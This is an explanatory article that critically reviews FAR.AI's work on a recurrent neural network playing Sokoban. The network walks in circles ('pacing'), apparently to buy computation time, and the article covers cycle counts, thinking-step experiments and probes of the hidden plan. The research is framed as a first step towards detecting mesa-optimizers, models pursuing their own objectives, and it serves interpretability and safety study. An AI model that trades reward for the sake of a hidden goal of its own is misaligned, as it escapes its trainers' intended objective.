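# Pacing by recurrent Sokoban agents and the evidence that it buys computation time

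## The game, the network and the discovery of pacing

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled room until every box stands on a marked square. AI researchers use it to test planning, because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained a small neural network to play it. On some levels the network walked its player in a circle, without touching a box, before getting on with the puzzle, even though every step reduced its reward. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they called this "pacing" and proposed that it gives the network time to work out a plan.

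*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which announced the results, described the work on Sokoban as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on an objective of their own. That objective may differ from the one their trainers had in mind. A network that gives up reward to gain computation would be a small, inspectable example of a system that accepts a loss now for the sake of a later goal. Whether that description is right depends on the evidence, so "pacing" here means only the movement (a walk that returns to where it began and touches no box) and implies no purpose.

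### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

The room is a grid of squares. The player moves one square up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, because pushing it out would require the player to stand inside a wall. If the corner is not a target square, the level can no longer be solved and is called "locked".

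A box stuck in a corner is easy to notice, but other mistakes only show several moves later. For example, pushing a box onto the nearest target may close off the only corridor to another target. A player who always takes the quickest available point will therefore make some levels unsolvable that a more patient player would solve. Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban in its general form is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

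The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2018 as *boxoban levels*. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid, and because the outer ring is always wall, the playable area is 8×8. The level generator comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017), whose agents played a newly generated level in every episode and so could not memorise particular puzzles.

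Boxoban has three grades of difficulty. The unfiltered set contains the generator's output, with 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. For the medium set, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, generated new levels and kept those that a weaker network failed to solve in ten attempts, leaving 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. For the hard set, they trained a stronger network on unfiltered and medium levels together until it solved around 85%, then kept the first 3,332 medium-type levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

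The weaker network used to filter the medium levels had its memory wiped at every step, so these are levels on which a network that carries nothing over between steps tends to fail. If memory and extra computation help anywhere, they should help there. Most measurements of pacing come from the medium levels, and the size of an effect on them is weak evidence of its size on ordinary levels.

FAR.AI's agents lose 0.1 points per step. They gain 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lose 1 for pushing it off, and gain 10 for finishing the level. Solving a level with four boxes to place therefore earns 14 points before step penalties, or 11 after them if the solution takes 30 steps, the median length on the unfiltered training levels. Walking one square and back loses 0.2 points. Guez and colleagues report a step penalty of 0.01 for their own experiments, a tenth of FAR.AI's. If that figure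 is right, the original agents lost much less by idling.

### DRC(3,3), step by step

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from DeepMind. In the notation DRC(D,N), D is the number of stacked recurrent layers and N is the number of times the network runs through the stack before it chooses a move. FAR.AI's main agent is DRC(3,3).

1. The network receives an image of the level, 10×10 pixels, one coloured pixel for each square.
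2. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into 32 numbers per square. (A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, a filter, at every position of the image.)
3. Three ConvLSTM layers process the result in order. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with memory: for each square it holds 32 stored values and 32 output values, and it updates both from the encoded image, from the layer below and from its own previous contents.
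4. The network runs through the three layers twice more, with the same weights and the same encoded image but with the memory that the last pass left behind. One pass is a "tick".
5. After the third tick, a small ordinary network with 256 hidden units reads the outputs of the top layer and produces two things: a probability for each of the four moves (the policy) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the value).
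6. The memory stays. The next step of the game starts from it.

Written as a formula, with *i*ₜ for the encoded image at step *t*, *s*ₜ for the whole contents of the memory and *f* for one tick:

*s*ₜ = *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ)

Inside a layer, the stored values *c* and the outputs *h* follow the usual pattern of an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose "gates" regulate how much to keep and how much to write:

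new *c* = forget gate × old *c* + input gate × candidate values

*h* = output gate × tanh(new *c*)

The network recomputes the gates and candidate values at every tick. The first layer also receives the top layer's output from the previous tick, so information can flow down as well as up. Each layer receives the average and maximum of its own previous outputs over the whole grid, and this summary reaches every square at once.

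The network carries its hidden state from step to step. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same trained network and identified 59 of its 96 output channels as holding future moves. When they zeroed the carried-over values of those channels, so that the network had to recompute them from the current image, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

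The full model has 1,285,125 parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the final network that outputs the move. Guez and colleagues reported over two million for the same design. FAR.AI asked them about the difference and learned that some of the published counts were typographical errors.

### Why an idle step is worth three ticks

Suppose the player stands on square A and the network, after three ticks on the level, moves it right to B. The network runs three ticks on the new image and moves the player back to A. No boxes have moved, so the puzzle is the same as before, but the network's memory has changed. By the time the network chooses its next move, it has run nine ticks on this arrangement of boxes instead of three, and it may choose differently from the same position.

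A network without memory gains nothing in this way, because the same image always produces the same output. For comparison, FAR.AI trained such a network, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) with 3.07 million parameters.

More ticks could plausibly help a network built like this one. The filters in the recurrent layers cover 3×3 squares, so detailed information can move at most one square per layer pass, or nine squares in a single step of nine passes. Tracing a winding path of more than nine squares from one end therefore takes more than one step. Taufeeque and colleagues dissected the network and found filters that extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and that retract it when it runs into an obstacle.

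Every step that moves no box gives the network three more ticks of computation on the same arrangement of boxes, whether the player is circling or making a necessary walk to a distant box. The network's wiring alone guarantees that pacing supplies computation, but evidence is needed to tell whether the network paces *because* of that computation or whether the circles are ordinary mistakes that happen to provide it.

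### Training

FAR.AI trained the agent by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the training algorithm is not given the game's rules to search through. It lets the network play, then makes moves more likely if they turned out better than the network's own value estimate and less likely if they turned out worse. FAR.AI used the IMPALA algorithm, which runs many games in parallel. Each round collected 20 steps from each of 256 games and then adjusted the weights. Training stopped after 2,002,944,000 steps, or about 391,000 rounds, slightly over the two-billion target because of a rounding error. The agent trained only on unfiltered levels, and each game ended after a random limit of between 91 and 120 steps if the level was still unsolved.

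The discount rate was 0.97, so a reward *k* steps away counts for 0.97ᵏ of its face value. Ten points for finishing a level 30 steps from now are worth about four points now. An idle step therefore lowers the agent's return both by incurring the 0.1 penalty and by reducing the value of every later reward by 3%. Pacing can raise the return only if it lets the agent solve enough levels that it would otherwise have failed.

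The finished agent solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium validation levels, a part of the medium set that FAR.AI kept out of training. The ResNet solved 97.9% and 59.4%. Taufeeque and colleagues found the original results hard to reproduce, and their training runs varied more than DeepMind's, but their learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the published ones.

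### Thinking steps, cycles and probes

Experiments on pacing need a way to give the network extra computation without advancing the game. A "thinking step" does this by feeding the network the same image again, running the three ticks so that its memory updates, and discarding the move it chooses. For the network, this is close to pacing but not identical, because pacing changes the player's position, and therefore the image, and uses up reward and time.

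A "cycle" is a sequence of steps that starts and ends in the same game state. Pacing covers only cycles in which the player touches no box, although a player could in principle also complete a cycle by pushing a box out and back again.

FAR.AI uses "plan" to mean a sequence of future actions represented in the network's hidden state. To look for a plan, researchers train a "probe", a simple and usually linear model that predicts a chosen fact from the network's activations. FAR.AI's most useful probe predicts, for each square, the direction in which a box will leave it, if one ever does.

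On most squares no box ever moves, so a probe that always predicted no movement would be right nearly everywhere but useless. The F1 score does not reward such a probe. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of real events it detects, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a probe marks ten squares, eight of them correctly, and misses eight others, its precision is 80%, its recall 50% and its F1 score about 62%.

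### From thinking time to pacing

In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind asked what a planner should be able to do, rather than requiring it to have an explicit model of the world and a procedure that looks ahead in it, as many definitions of planning do. They proposed that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from modest amounts of data, and get better when it has longer to think. DRC(3,3) did well on the first two. It solved 99% of unfiltered test levels after a billion steps of training, against 84% for a rerun of Racanière's agent, which used an explicit model of the game to imagine futures.

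For the third test, Guez and colleagues made trained networks take up to ten actions without effect at the start of each game, each amounting to a thinking step. On medium levels, with five networks and the same 5,000 levels for each, the solve rate rose by about 5%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later put the gain at 4.7% for ten repetitions of the first image. A simpler recurrent network without convolutions showed no such gain, so longer running time alone does not explain it. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy that it refines over a series of identical steps. The behavioural test could not show what that strategy was. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) still treated it as an open question whether the network really plans or uses a set of complicated learned heuristics that resembles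 planning.

FAR.AI's 2024 replication again found that thinking steps help, and it also found pacing. In the announcement, Taufeeque and colleagues described an agent that began a level by pacing as if "buying time", and that took a more direct route when the experimenters gave it thinking steps first. FAR.AI's agent had only the four moves, whereas Guez and colleagues at DeepMind mention five actions, presumably the four moves and one that does nothing. An agent that can stand still doesn't need to pace to gain time, which could be part of why nobody reported pacing in 2019.

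Their paper exists in three versions, and it matters which one a claim comes from. The first dates from 22 July 2024. The announcement the next day presented a "black-box behavioral analysis", one that studies only what the agent does, and left the details of the internal process to others. Even so, the group claimed confirmation that the network uses cycles to form a plan, because the cycles disappeared when the network got thinking steps in their place.

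The second version, dated 24 October 2024, added probes with which the group could predict the agent's future actions from its hidden state. The group could also change what the agent did next by editing that state. According to the abstract, the network "learns to give itself extra computation steps in complex situations".

The third version, of 30 May 2025, gives pacing its own section and presents the claim as a two-part hypothesis that training gives the network an incentive to pace and that the purpose of pacing is to give the plan time to develop. It includes measurements of how fast the plan changes during cycles, and agents retrained with an action that does nothing. It also acknowledges that a small fraction of the cycles could be accidental. The dissection of the same network that followed in June 2025 mentions pacing only briefly and less cautiously, as a sign that "the policy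 seeks test-time compute when needed".

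## What the agent does when left alone

The simplest evidence for pacing comes from watching the agent play with no thinking steps and no changes to its memory. Taufeeque and colleagues followed one game from the medium validation set square by square. They labelled the boxes A to D, gave each target the lowercase letter of the box that ends up on it, and marked three other squares x, y and z.

The agent first walks down to y, up to c, a target with no box on it yet, down to z, back up to y and then to z again, without pushing anything. It then solves the level. It pushes A onto its target, parks B on x, moves C to the square where B used to be, and finishes with B, C and D in that order. When the experimenters gave it six thinking steps before the game, it walked straight to A and played the same solution.

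This solution seems to take some working out, because the agent moves both B and C to temporary squares before it pushes either of them home. The network could plausibly have spent the detour finding it. Taufeeque and colleagues picked this level as one of three to illustrate different effects of thinking time, and in another of the three the thinking steps led to a slower solution. The example shows that the agent sometimes loops before it plays well, but we would need a count to know how often.

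### How often and when the agent loops

Taufeeque and colleagues counted loops without guessing at their purpose by looking for cycles, in which the player and all the boxes return to where they were. In the announcement, they use "cycles" and "pacing" interchangeably, although a count of cycles can also include loops that move boxes.

A single detour can contain several cycles. In the case study, the return to y completes one cycle and the return to z completes another, and the two share some steps. Counting both would count part of the detour twice, so the group merged overlapping cycles. That left 13,702 cycles on the medium validation set, which has 50,000 levels that DeepMind selected for their difficulty. If the count covers one game on each level, the agent made about 27 cycles per 100 levels, and at least 72% of the games had no cycle.

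Most of the cycles start within the first five steps. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides of a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports a median start at step 4 and a mean of 8.3. The researchers describe the agent as waiting for a "eureka moment" before it starts to move the boxes. The timing fits that description, because only a push can make a level unsolvable, so extra computation should be most useful before the first push.

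The cycles also tend to be isolated. After 98.8% of them, the agent played at least as many steps as the cycle had lasted before starting another. An agent that loops until it has a plan and then carries it out would behave like this. However, some of the effect comes from how cycles are counted. If the player shuttles between the same two squares ten times, the overlapping repeats count as one long cycle, not as several in a row. Short cycles also qualify as isolated easily, since a two-step cycle needs only two cycle-free steps after it.

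### Loops that have nothing to do with thinking time

Some cycles occur after the agent has made the level unsolvable. It then often circles until the time limit, which is 120 steps in the evaluations. No move can end the game early, and every move carries the same penalty. If the agent can't usefully place any more boxes, all walks earn the same return, and more computation would not help.

These cycles could inflate the total. The agent fails on 23.4% of the 50,000 medium validation levels, or about 11,700, though not all of those levels are locked. Taufeeque and colleagues say they excluded locked levels from a later experiment with retrained agents, but they don't mention excluding them from the total of 13,702.

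The start times limit how much this matters. A start time cannot be negative, so if the mean is 8.3, at most 28% of the cycles can begin at step 30 or later, assuming the slides and the paper describe the same cycles. This limit is loose because a level can lock well before step 30. But half of the cycles begin by step 4, and the agent needs more than six steps on average to deal with its first box. Circling in locked levels therefore probably accounts for many of the late cycles but few of the early ones. The early cycles are better evidence for pacing, and the total of 13,702 should be read as an upper limit on how often the agent paced.

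The agent can also get stuck moving boxes in a loop. On one medium training level, it pushes a box onto a target, takes it off again, puts a second box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. The points for placing and removing a box cancel out, so the loop only adds step penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the mistake to Sussman's anomaly, a problem known since 1973 in which a planner that works on its subgoals one at a time keeps undoing one to achieve another. They rarely observed such cases. The loop meets the definition of a cycle, but it isn't pacing, and more time evidently doesn't get the agent out of it.

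### Waiting, indecision or noise

The remaining cases are the early loops in which the player touches no box. They have at least two possible explanations besides a need for time to compute.

One possible explanation for the pacing is noise. When no move is clearly more probable than the others, small changes in the network's memory can switch its choice back and forth. Training slightly encourages this, because the objective includes a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Noise could also fit the early start times. The network begins each level with no plan in its memory, so it is probably least certain in the first few steps, and noise would then cause most of its reversals there.

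The agent can also be indecisive. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with an artificial level that has a single box next to a target and two equally good routes for the player. The best strategy is to pick either route and follow it, but the agent takes three steps to the right, walks back to where it started, and goes left. This six-step detour lowers its score by 0.6 points.

The group used a probe to predict the player's future path from the hidden state. During the first three steps, the predicted path grew towards the box, and it connected only after the third. The agent then turned round and took the left-hand route. When the experimenters edited the hidden state on the first step to favour one of the routes, the agent followed that route without turning back.

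The detour is clearly pacing by the definition used here, and it gives the network the time it needs to complete a path. But a simpler explanation for why the agent walked right is that it acted on a half-finished plan, which then changed. If so, the extra computation is still useful, but it is a side effect of the mistake. An agent that was waiting for a plan would make the same moves, so we can't tell the two apart from the moves alone.

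The toy level is a nearly empty room, which is unfamiliar to an agent trained only on levels with four boxes, and exact ties between routes may be rare in ordinary levels. Still, the walk in the case study (down to y, up to c, down to z, up to y) could also be a series of false starts, each towards a different box. The moves alone don't show how many of the cycles are accidental, because waiting, indecision and noise would all produce loops at the start of the level.

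If the agent paces because it is undecided, each leg of a loop should head towards something it plans to do at that moment, whereas if it is only passing time, the legs can go anywhere. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the moves in each loop with the plan in the hidden state.

### Whether the agent paces more on harder levels

In the announcement, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the agent paces "on harder levels" to get enough computation to find a solution. If that is right, it would be evidence against noise as the whole explanation and would suggest that the agent takes more time where it needs more. Testing this requires comparing pacing rates on easy and hard levels, but neither the announcement nor the paper reports cycle rates by difficulty. The count of 13,702 comes from the medium levels alone.

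A figure for the hard levels can be worked out indirectly. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent is in a cycle, using games on the hard set, and compared it with a dummy probe that always answers yes. The dummy has an F1 score of 12.8%. It never misses a cycle, so its recall is 100%, and its precision is simply the share *p* of steps that really belong to a cycle. That gives

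F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*) = 0.128, so *p* ≈ 0.068

On the hard levels, about one step in fifteen is part of a cycle. This figure is of limited use for the question because there is no matching figure for easier levels, and the probe data leave out the first five steps of every game, when most cycles on the medium levels begin. The agent also often fails on hard levels, so some of these steps may well come from circling after a lock.

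That last problem would affect any simple comparison between the sets. The agent fails far more often on medium levels than on unfiltered ones, and it tends to circle after locking a level, so it would make more cycles on medium levels even if it paced equally often on both. A fair comparison would count only cycles completed before the first push, on levels the agent goes on to solve, and would give the rate for each difficulty. This would need no new training, because FAR.AI has released the trained agent and the levels are public.

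There is evidence that imposed thinking steps help more on levels with longer optimal solutions. This makes it plausible that the agent paces more on such levels, but doesn't show that it does. So far, only individual examples support the claim that pacing is associated with harder levels.

### Whether the agent could have stood still

The original agent has no action for standing still (a "NOOP"), so Taufeeque and colleagues remark that it has to pace to get extra time. But in most versions of Sokoban a player can try to walk into a wall. If the attempt leaves the player in place and still counts as a step, the agent could wait without pacing whenever it stood next to a wall. It would lose the same 0.1 points and get the same three ticks as it does for a step of pacing.

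In FAR.AI's version of Sokoban, walking into a wall probably uses up a step without changing the grid. FAR.AI wrote its own fast version of the game based on an existing program, Schrader's *gym sokoban* (2018), in which a player moves only if no wall or box blocks the next square. InstaDeep, an AI company, maintains a separate version with the same penalty of 0.1 per step, and documents that walking into a wall has this effect there. FAR.AI's version could still differ from both.

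An odd length in a histogram of merged cycles does not show that the agent made a blocked move, unless the length is one, which only a blocked move can produce. If the floor is coloured like a chessboard, every successful move takes the player to a square of the other colour. A walk that returns to its starting square without a blocked move therefore has an even number of steps, so a single cycle of odd length must include a blocked move. Merged cycles can have odd lengths without one. For example, a player who goes from one square to a neighbouring one, back, and across again makes two overlapping cycles of two steps each, which merge into a stretch of three. It would be more reliable to run the released agent and count the steps that change nothing on the board.

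A blocked move gets the player no closer to any box, so it is hard to explain as a false start along one of two routes. If the agent often walks into walls at the start of a level and then plays a good solution, that would be better evidence of waiting than the circles are, though a noisy agent would also bump into walls. If the agent could wait this way but almost never does, its preference for walking needs an explanation. Training may have taught the network to avoid blocked moves because they usually waste a step. Or walking may be more useful when the plan is incomplete, since a step may turn out to lead towards the right box. In that case, the circles would be partly guesses that did not work out.

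## Experiments that give the agent time to think

If the agent circles because it needs more time to compute, it should circle less when it gets that time in some other way. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the trained DRC(3,3) thinking steps, during which the network runs while the player stands still. They gave it these steps at the start of each level in one experiment, and in the other they let it play until a cycle was about to begin and gave it the steps then.

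Neither experiment changes the network's weights or the level. Only the agent's memory is different when it next chooses a move, so any systematic difference in its play comes from the change in memory.

### Thinking before the first move

Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that the agent otherwise makes in the first five steps of play. (DRC(1,1), a smaller network of the same design, lost more than 60% of its cycles when it got extra thinking steps.)

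This result counts against some mundane explanations for circling. If the layout of certain levels made the agent retrace its steps, or if it reversed direction at random at a steady rate, it would still do so after standing still. The result does not rule out noise that is strongest at the start of a level, because that noise would fade during the thinking steps. By the agent's first real move after six thinking steps, the network has run 21 ticks instead of three, and whatever makes its early choices unstable may have passed.

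The five-step window is also narrow, so a cycle that the agent postponed to its eighth move would count as one that disappeared. Counting cycles over the whole game would show whether they disappeared or were only postponed. The count would have to exclude cycles in locked levels, because thinking steps also change how many levels the agent locks.

Giving the network six steps to think at the start reduced its pacing by 75%, so Taufeeque and colleagues' statement in a forum post that it no longer paces under these conditions is too strong. The remaining quarter could be accidental or could come from levels on which six steps are not enough.

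### Putting thinking steps in place of a cycle

The substitution experiment is more precise. If the agent would begin a four-step circle at step 3 of an undisturbed game, the experimenters stop it there, hold the player still for four thinking steps, and then let the agent play on. Circling and standing still both give the network twelve ticks on the same arrangement of boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent *N* thinking steps for each of the 13,702 cycles they had found on the medium validation levels, where *N* was the length of the cycle. In 86.74% of cases, the agent did not start a cycle immediately after these steps. In 82.39%, it did not start one within the next *N* steps.

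Whether 82.39% is a lot depends on the comparison:

| What happens where an *N*-step cycle would begin | Share of cases with no cycle in the *N* steps that follow |
|---|---|
| The agent plays on undisturbed | 0% |
| The agent gets *N* thinking steps | 82.39% |
| The agent walks the cycle, and the count starts after it | 98.8% |

The first row is zero because the group chose only points where the agent did start a cycle. Thinking steps prevent most of these cycles, but standing still is not as good as walking, because the agent is more likely to circle after thinking steps than after a real cycle. A cycle soon follows 17.6% of the substitutions, or about 2,400, compared with 1.2% of real cycles, or about 160.

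In the announcement, Taufeeque and colleagues cited only the more favorable comparison. They wrote that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" and took this as confirmation of their interpretation. The figure supports a weaker claim, that thinking steps can usually replace a cycle but are less reliable than walking it.

Part of the gap may come from how cycles are counted. Merging repeated laps into one cycle keeps the 98.8% high. If the agent circles after thinking steps, the new cycle has no earlier lap to merge with, so it always counts. A fairer comparison would treat repeated laps the same way in both conditions. This would probably narrow the gap, though nobody has shown by how much.

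Another possible cause is that thinking steps differ from what the network encountered in training. There, the player almost always moved when the network chose a move, except perhaps when a wall blocked it. During a thinking step, the network chooses a move but then receives an unchanged image. A network that has learned to update its memory as the player moves may get less useful computation from three ticks during a thinking step than from three ticks while walking.

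The group also compared the agent's play after the cycle with the original game. In at least 60% of cases, every state matched for 30 steps or more. A typical solution on the unfiltered levels takes 30 steps, so in many of these cases the agent probably replayed most or all of its original solution.

This test counts two games as different if even one move differs. Going up and then right instead of right and then up is enough, even if every box follows the same route, so 60% probably understates how often the agent kept to the same solution. But the agent may already have settled most of its solution before the cycle began, in which case almost any brief interruption would leave its later moves the same. To check this, we would need to know how often games match after an interruption that gives the network no useful computation.

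### What the extra time buys

Besides reducing cycles, extra thinking time helped the agent solve more levels. With six thinking steps at the start, the share of medium validation levels that it solved rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. More steps brought no further gain, and beyond 16 the share fell slightly.

The net gain combines changes in both directions. The agent solved 6.87% of the levels only with the thinking steps and 2.23% only without them, which is about 3,400 levels gained and 1,100 lost on a set of 50,000. With the thinking steps, the agent therefore solved 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed and failed 3% of those it would otherwise have solved.

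With thinking steps, the agent solved three times as many previously failed levels as it lost, so the extra time improves its play. Some of these changes could be luck, since any small change to the network's memory might change a close decision, but luck alone would produce about as many losses as gains.

In one of the three case studies, the agent without thinking steps pushes box C one square to the right, then goes back to push A onto its target. This order leaves B unable to reach its own target, and by then the mistake cannot be undone. After six thinking steps, the agent pushes A first and solves the level.

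To see whether haste of this kind is typical, the group measured when the agent placed each box. Over all levels, thinking time hardly changed the average placement time for the first three boxes. On the rescued levels, the agent placed these boxes much later when it had thinking steps. Without them, it placed the first box about four steps too early. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is greedy by default and that thinking time makes it less greedy.

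However, they picked these levels because the agent failed without thinking steps and succeeded with them. Comparing games with and without thinking steps on these levels therefore also compares successful games with failed ones, and failed games may well contain more hasty pushes whatever the cause. The same recorded games would be enough to check this, using the levels that the agent solved without thinking steps but failed with them. If the agent also places the first boxes too early in those failed games, then haste is common in failed games generally and is weak evidence of what thinking does.

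The result for the fourth box is even harder to interpret. In the announcement, Taufeeque and colleagues report that on rescued levels the agent places it sooner after thinking, but in their forum post they describe the time as barely changed. Without thinking steps, the agent fails these levels, so it never has all four boxes on targets at once. It can place a fourth box only if it has taken another off its target, so the average time for failed games depends on how the researchers treat games in which the agent never places a fourth box. If they recorded the time in those games as the 120-step limit, for example, any success would make the fourth box look faster. The delay in the first three boxes is more informative.

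The gains also depend on the length of the solution. Taufeeque and colleagues found the shortest solution to each level with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first, and grouped the levels by the smallest number of thinking steps with which the agent solved them. The shortest solution tended to be longer in levels that took more thinking steps. But the number of thinking steps was at most weakly related to the number of positions A* explored. If the network searched the same way as A*, we would expect the two to rise together.

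This network extends its planned paths square by square, so it would plausibly need more time for longer solutions. But chance could produce some of the same trend. A long solution has more places to go wrong, so the agent solves such levels less reliably with any number of thinking steps, and it may need several attempts with different numbers of steps before one succeeds. Counting the levels that the agent solves with a given number of steps and with every higher number would help to separate these explanations.

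The group suggests that pacing probably explains the improvement that Guez and colleagues had found when agents were forced to take thinking time. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always paced for as long as it needed would gain nothing from extra time. On the levels that the agent solves only when given six thinking steps, it could have walked in a circle before its first push, but it either didn't or stopped too soon. Pacing and the gain from thinking may both exist because plans improve with time, but the gain comes from time that the agent doesn't take on its own.

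### Whether the agent pays for thinking steps

If each thinking step carries the same 0.1-point penalty as a step of pacing, six of them would lower the agent's return by 0.6. A higher return despite the penalty would show that the agent gained more points from the extra time than it lost. If thinking steps carry no penalty, the experiment gives the agent penalty-free time to think, which it can't get in the game.

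Thinking steps do not appear to incur the step penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues define a thinking step as one in which the environment does not carry out the chosen action, and the environment applies the penalty. The returns also suggest that thinking steps are not penalized, because on 50.16% of the levels the agent earned exactly the same return with six thinking steps as without. If thinking steps were penalized, the agent would have had to finish each of those levels exactly six steps sooner or make up the 0.6 points in some other way, which is not believable for half the levels.

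This doesn't affect the success rates, but it does change what we can conclude about the agent's incentives. On that half of the levels, the thinking steps did not improve the return. An agent that had paced for six steps before playing the same game would have scored 0.6 points less on each. So the rise from 76.6% to 81.3% shows that time is useful, but not that taking six extra steps on every level would raise the agent's return.

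### When thinking does harm

Guez and colleagues reason that a planner should do better the longer it thinks. By that test, DRC(3,3) behaves like a planner for the first six steps and less like one afterwards. Six steps amount to 54 passes through a recurrent layer, which may be enough for a path to spread across an 8×8 room. That could explain why the gains level off, but not why the success rate eventually drops.

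Extra thinking time can make the agent's plan worse. The network revises its memory for as long as it runs, and no one has found a mechanism that makes it keep the best solution so far. In another of the case studies, the agent with no thinking steps pushes box C out of the way, places A and B, and then places C and D on its way back. After six thinking steps, it starts with B instead and has to walk back for A. It still solves the level, but more slowly.

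Recurrent networks also often get worse when they run for much longer than they did in training, a problem researchers call overthinking. With 32 thinking steps, DRC(3,3) processes the same image for 96 ticks, which would hardly ever have happened in training.

Larger levels show the benefits and limits of extra thinking time more clearly. The original network accepts only 10×10 levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage with simple probes that compute a move from the recurrent layers for a level of any size. They tested the modified network on human-made levels with up to 128 thinking steps. On most collections, two to four steps helped, but more did not. The agent solved one level with anything from 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It needed 128 steps to solve a level from the difficult XSokoban collection.

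These are single levels, and the group tried several amounts of thinking on each, so some successes and failures could be chance. A more systematic test used rooms of increasing size in which the player has to take boxes along a zig-zag corridor, a simple puzzle with a long route. The agent solved rooms up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it got. If lack of time were its only limitation, more steps should have helped, so something else must stop it, perhaps a tendency of the planned path to fade over long distances.

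### Useful computation or a disturbed memory

The substitution experiment shows that the agent usually does not need the change in position or image that walking produces to stop circling and continue solving the level. If it circled to reach a better starting square, for instance, standing still would not help.

But the experiment doesn't establish why the agent circles. On the artificial level with two equal routes, for example, thinking steps would prevent the detour even if it was only a false start, because the plan would change before the player had moved. Both experiments therefore fit an agent that circles to gain time for computation, but they also fit one that circles because it starts moving before it has computed enough.

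Alternatively, the agent may need no useful computation. If a cycle is only noise between two nearly equal moves, running the network for a few more ticks could let the memory settle on one move, even if the plan had not improved. The cycle would then disappear, as it does in the experiment.

The thinking steps may have prevented cycles simply by disturbing the agent's memory. This is a serious possibility because the group intervened only when a cycle was about to happen. If cycles depend on a delicate balance in the memory, almost any disturbance at that moment would prevent most of them. The 82% success rate would then reflect how fragile the cycles are, and thinking steps would be only one of many ways to prevent them.

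The higher solve rate is the best reply to the objection that the network merely becomes steadier in its choices, because steadiness alone would not obviously help it find the right order of pushes more often. But that result comes from adding thinking steps at the start of every level, whether or not the agent would have paced there. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report whether the agent solves as many levels when thinking steps replace a cycle as it does after the real cycle. A reader of the forum post also asked whether the network uses the time to plan or only to extract more complex features from the image, as a deeper network without memory would, and solve rates alone can't settle this.

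Several controls could separate these explanations, all of them on the existing network:

- **Freeze the memory.** The experimenters hold the player still for *N* steps but don't let the network update anything. If the agent always takes its most probable move, the cycle should then begin exactly as before. If it chooses partly at random, this control measures how many cycles disappear by luck.
- **Scramble the memory slightly.** They add a random change about as large as the one that *N* thinking steps produce, without running any extra ticks. If about 80% of the cycles still disappear, the original result says little about computation.
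- **Show the wrong level.** The network runs for *N* steps on the image of a different puzzle and then returns to its own. It does the same amount of computation, but none of it is useful here. If the agent circles to complete a plan, it should now circle at least as much as before.
- **Hold the plan still.** The experimenters fix the 59 channels that carry future moves at their old values during the thinking steps and let the rest of the memory change. If the cycles come back, what replaces them in the original experiment is probably the development of the plan.

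Taufeeque and colleagues report no control of this kind for either experiment. The last control would be the most informative but also the easiest to get wrong, because when the group strongly edited the hidden state in other experiments, the agent sometimes began to move at random, and random moves also produce cycles. A fair test would also hold an equal number of other channels fixed, to see whether the interference alone brings the cycles back.

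In this network, settling and planning may also be the same process. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network extends and retracts planned paths as it runs, so its memory may settle by completing a plan. Experiments should therefore test whether the memory holds a better plan at the end of a cycle than at the beginning, and whether the plan improves faster than it would on an ordinary walk.

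## What the hidden state shows during a cycle

If pacing gives the network time to plan, the plan in its hidden state should be poor when a cycle starts and improve while the player circles. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan from the hidden state step by step and compared cycles with ordinary play.

### Reading the plan

The box-direction probe used in this analysis predicts, for each square, which way a box will next leave it, if one ever does. Its only input is the network's memory for that square, which is 64 numbers from each of the three layers. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions form a map of the boxes' future routes.

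The group trained the probe on games from the hard levels, using the agent's later moves as the correct answers. The probe reaches an F1 score of 86.4% and predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen.

A probe can also pick up information that the network holds but never uses. To rule this out, the group edited the memory at a box's square just enough to switch the probe's output to another direction, then watched where the agent pushed the box. The agent pushed it in the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average. It seemed to resist edits that would have sent a box into an obvious dead end, so the group also tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if at least one worked without ruining the level. By that measure, the edits succeeded in 82.5% of cases. Edits based on a similar probe for the player's own route succeeded in only 7.1% and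 20.7% of cases on the two measures. The box routes therefore influence what the agent does, and it is reasonable to call them a plan.

The probe has some gaps that matter for pacing. It doesn't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes, or how the player will walk between them. In one of the earlier case studies, the agent failed because it pushed box C before box A, and a map of arrows could look the same for either order. The training data also excludes the first five steps of every game because the plan is still forming then, but most cycles begin in those steps.

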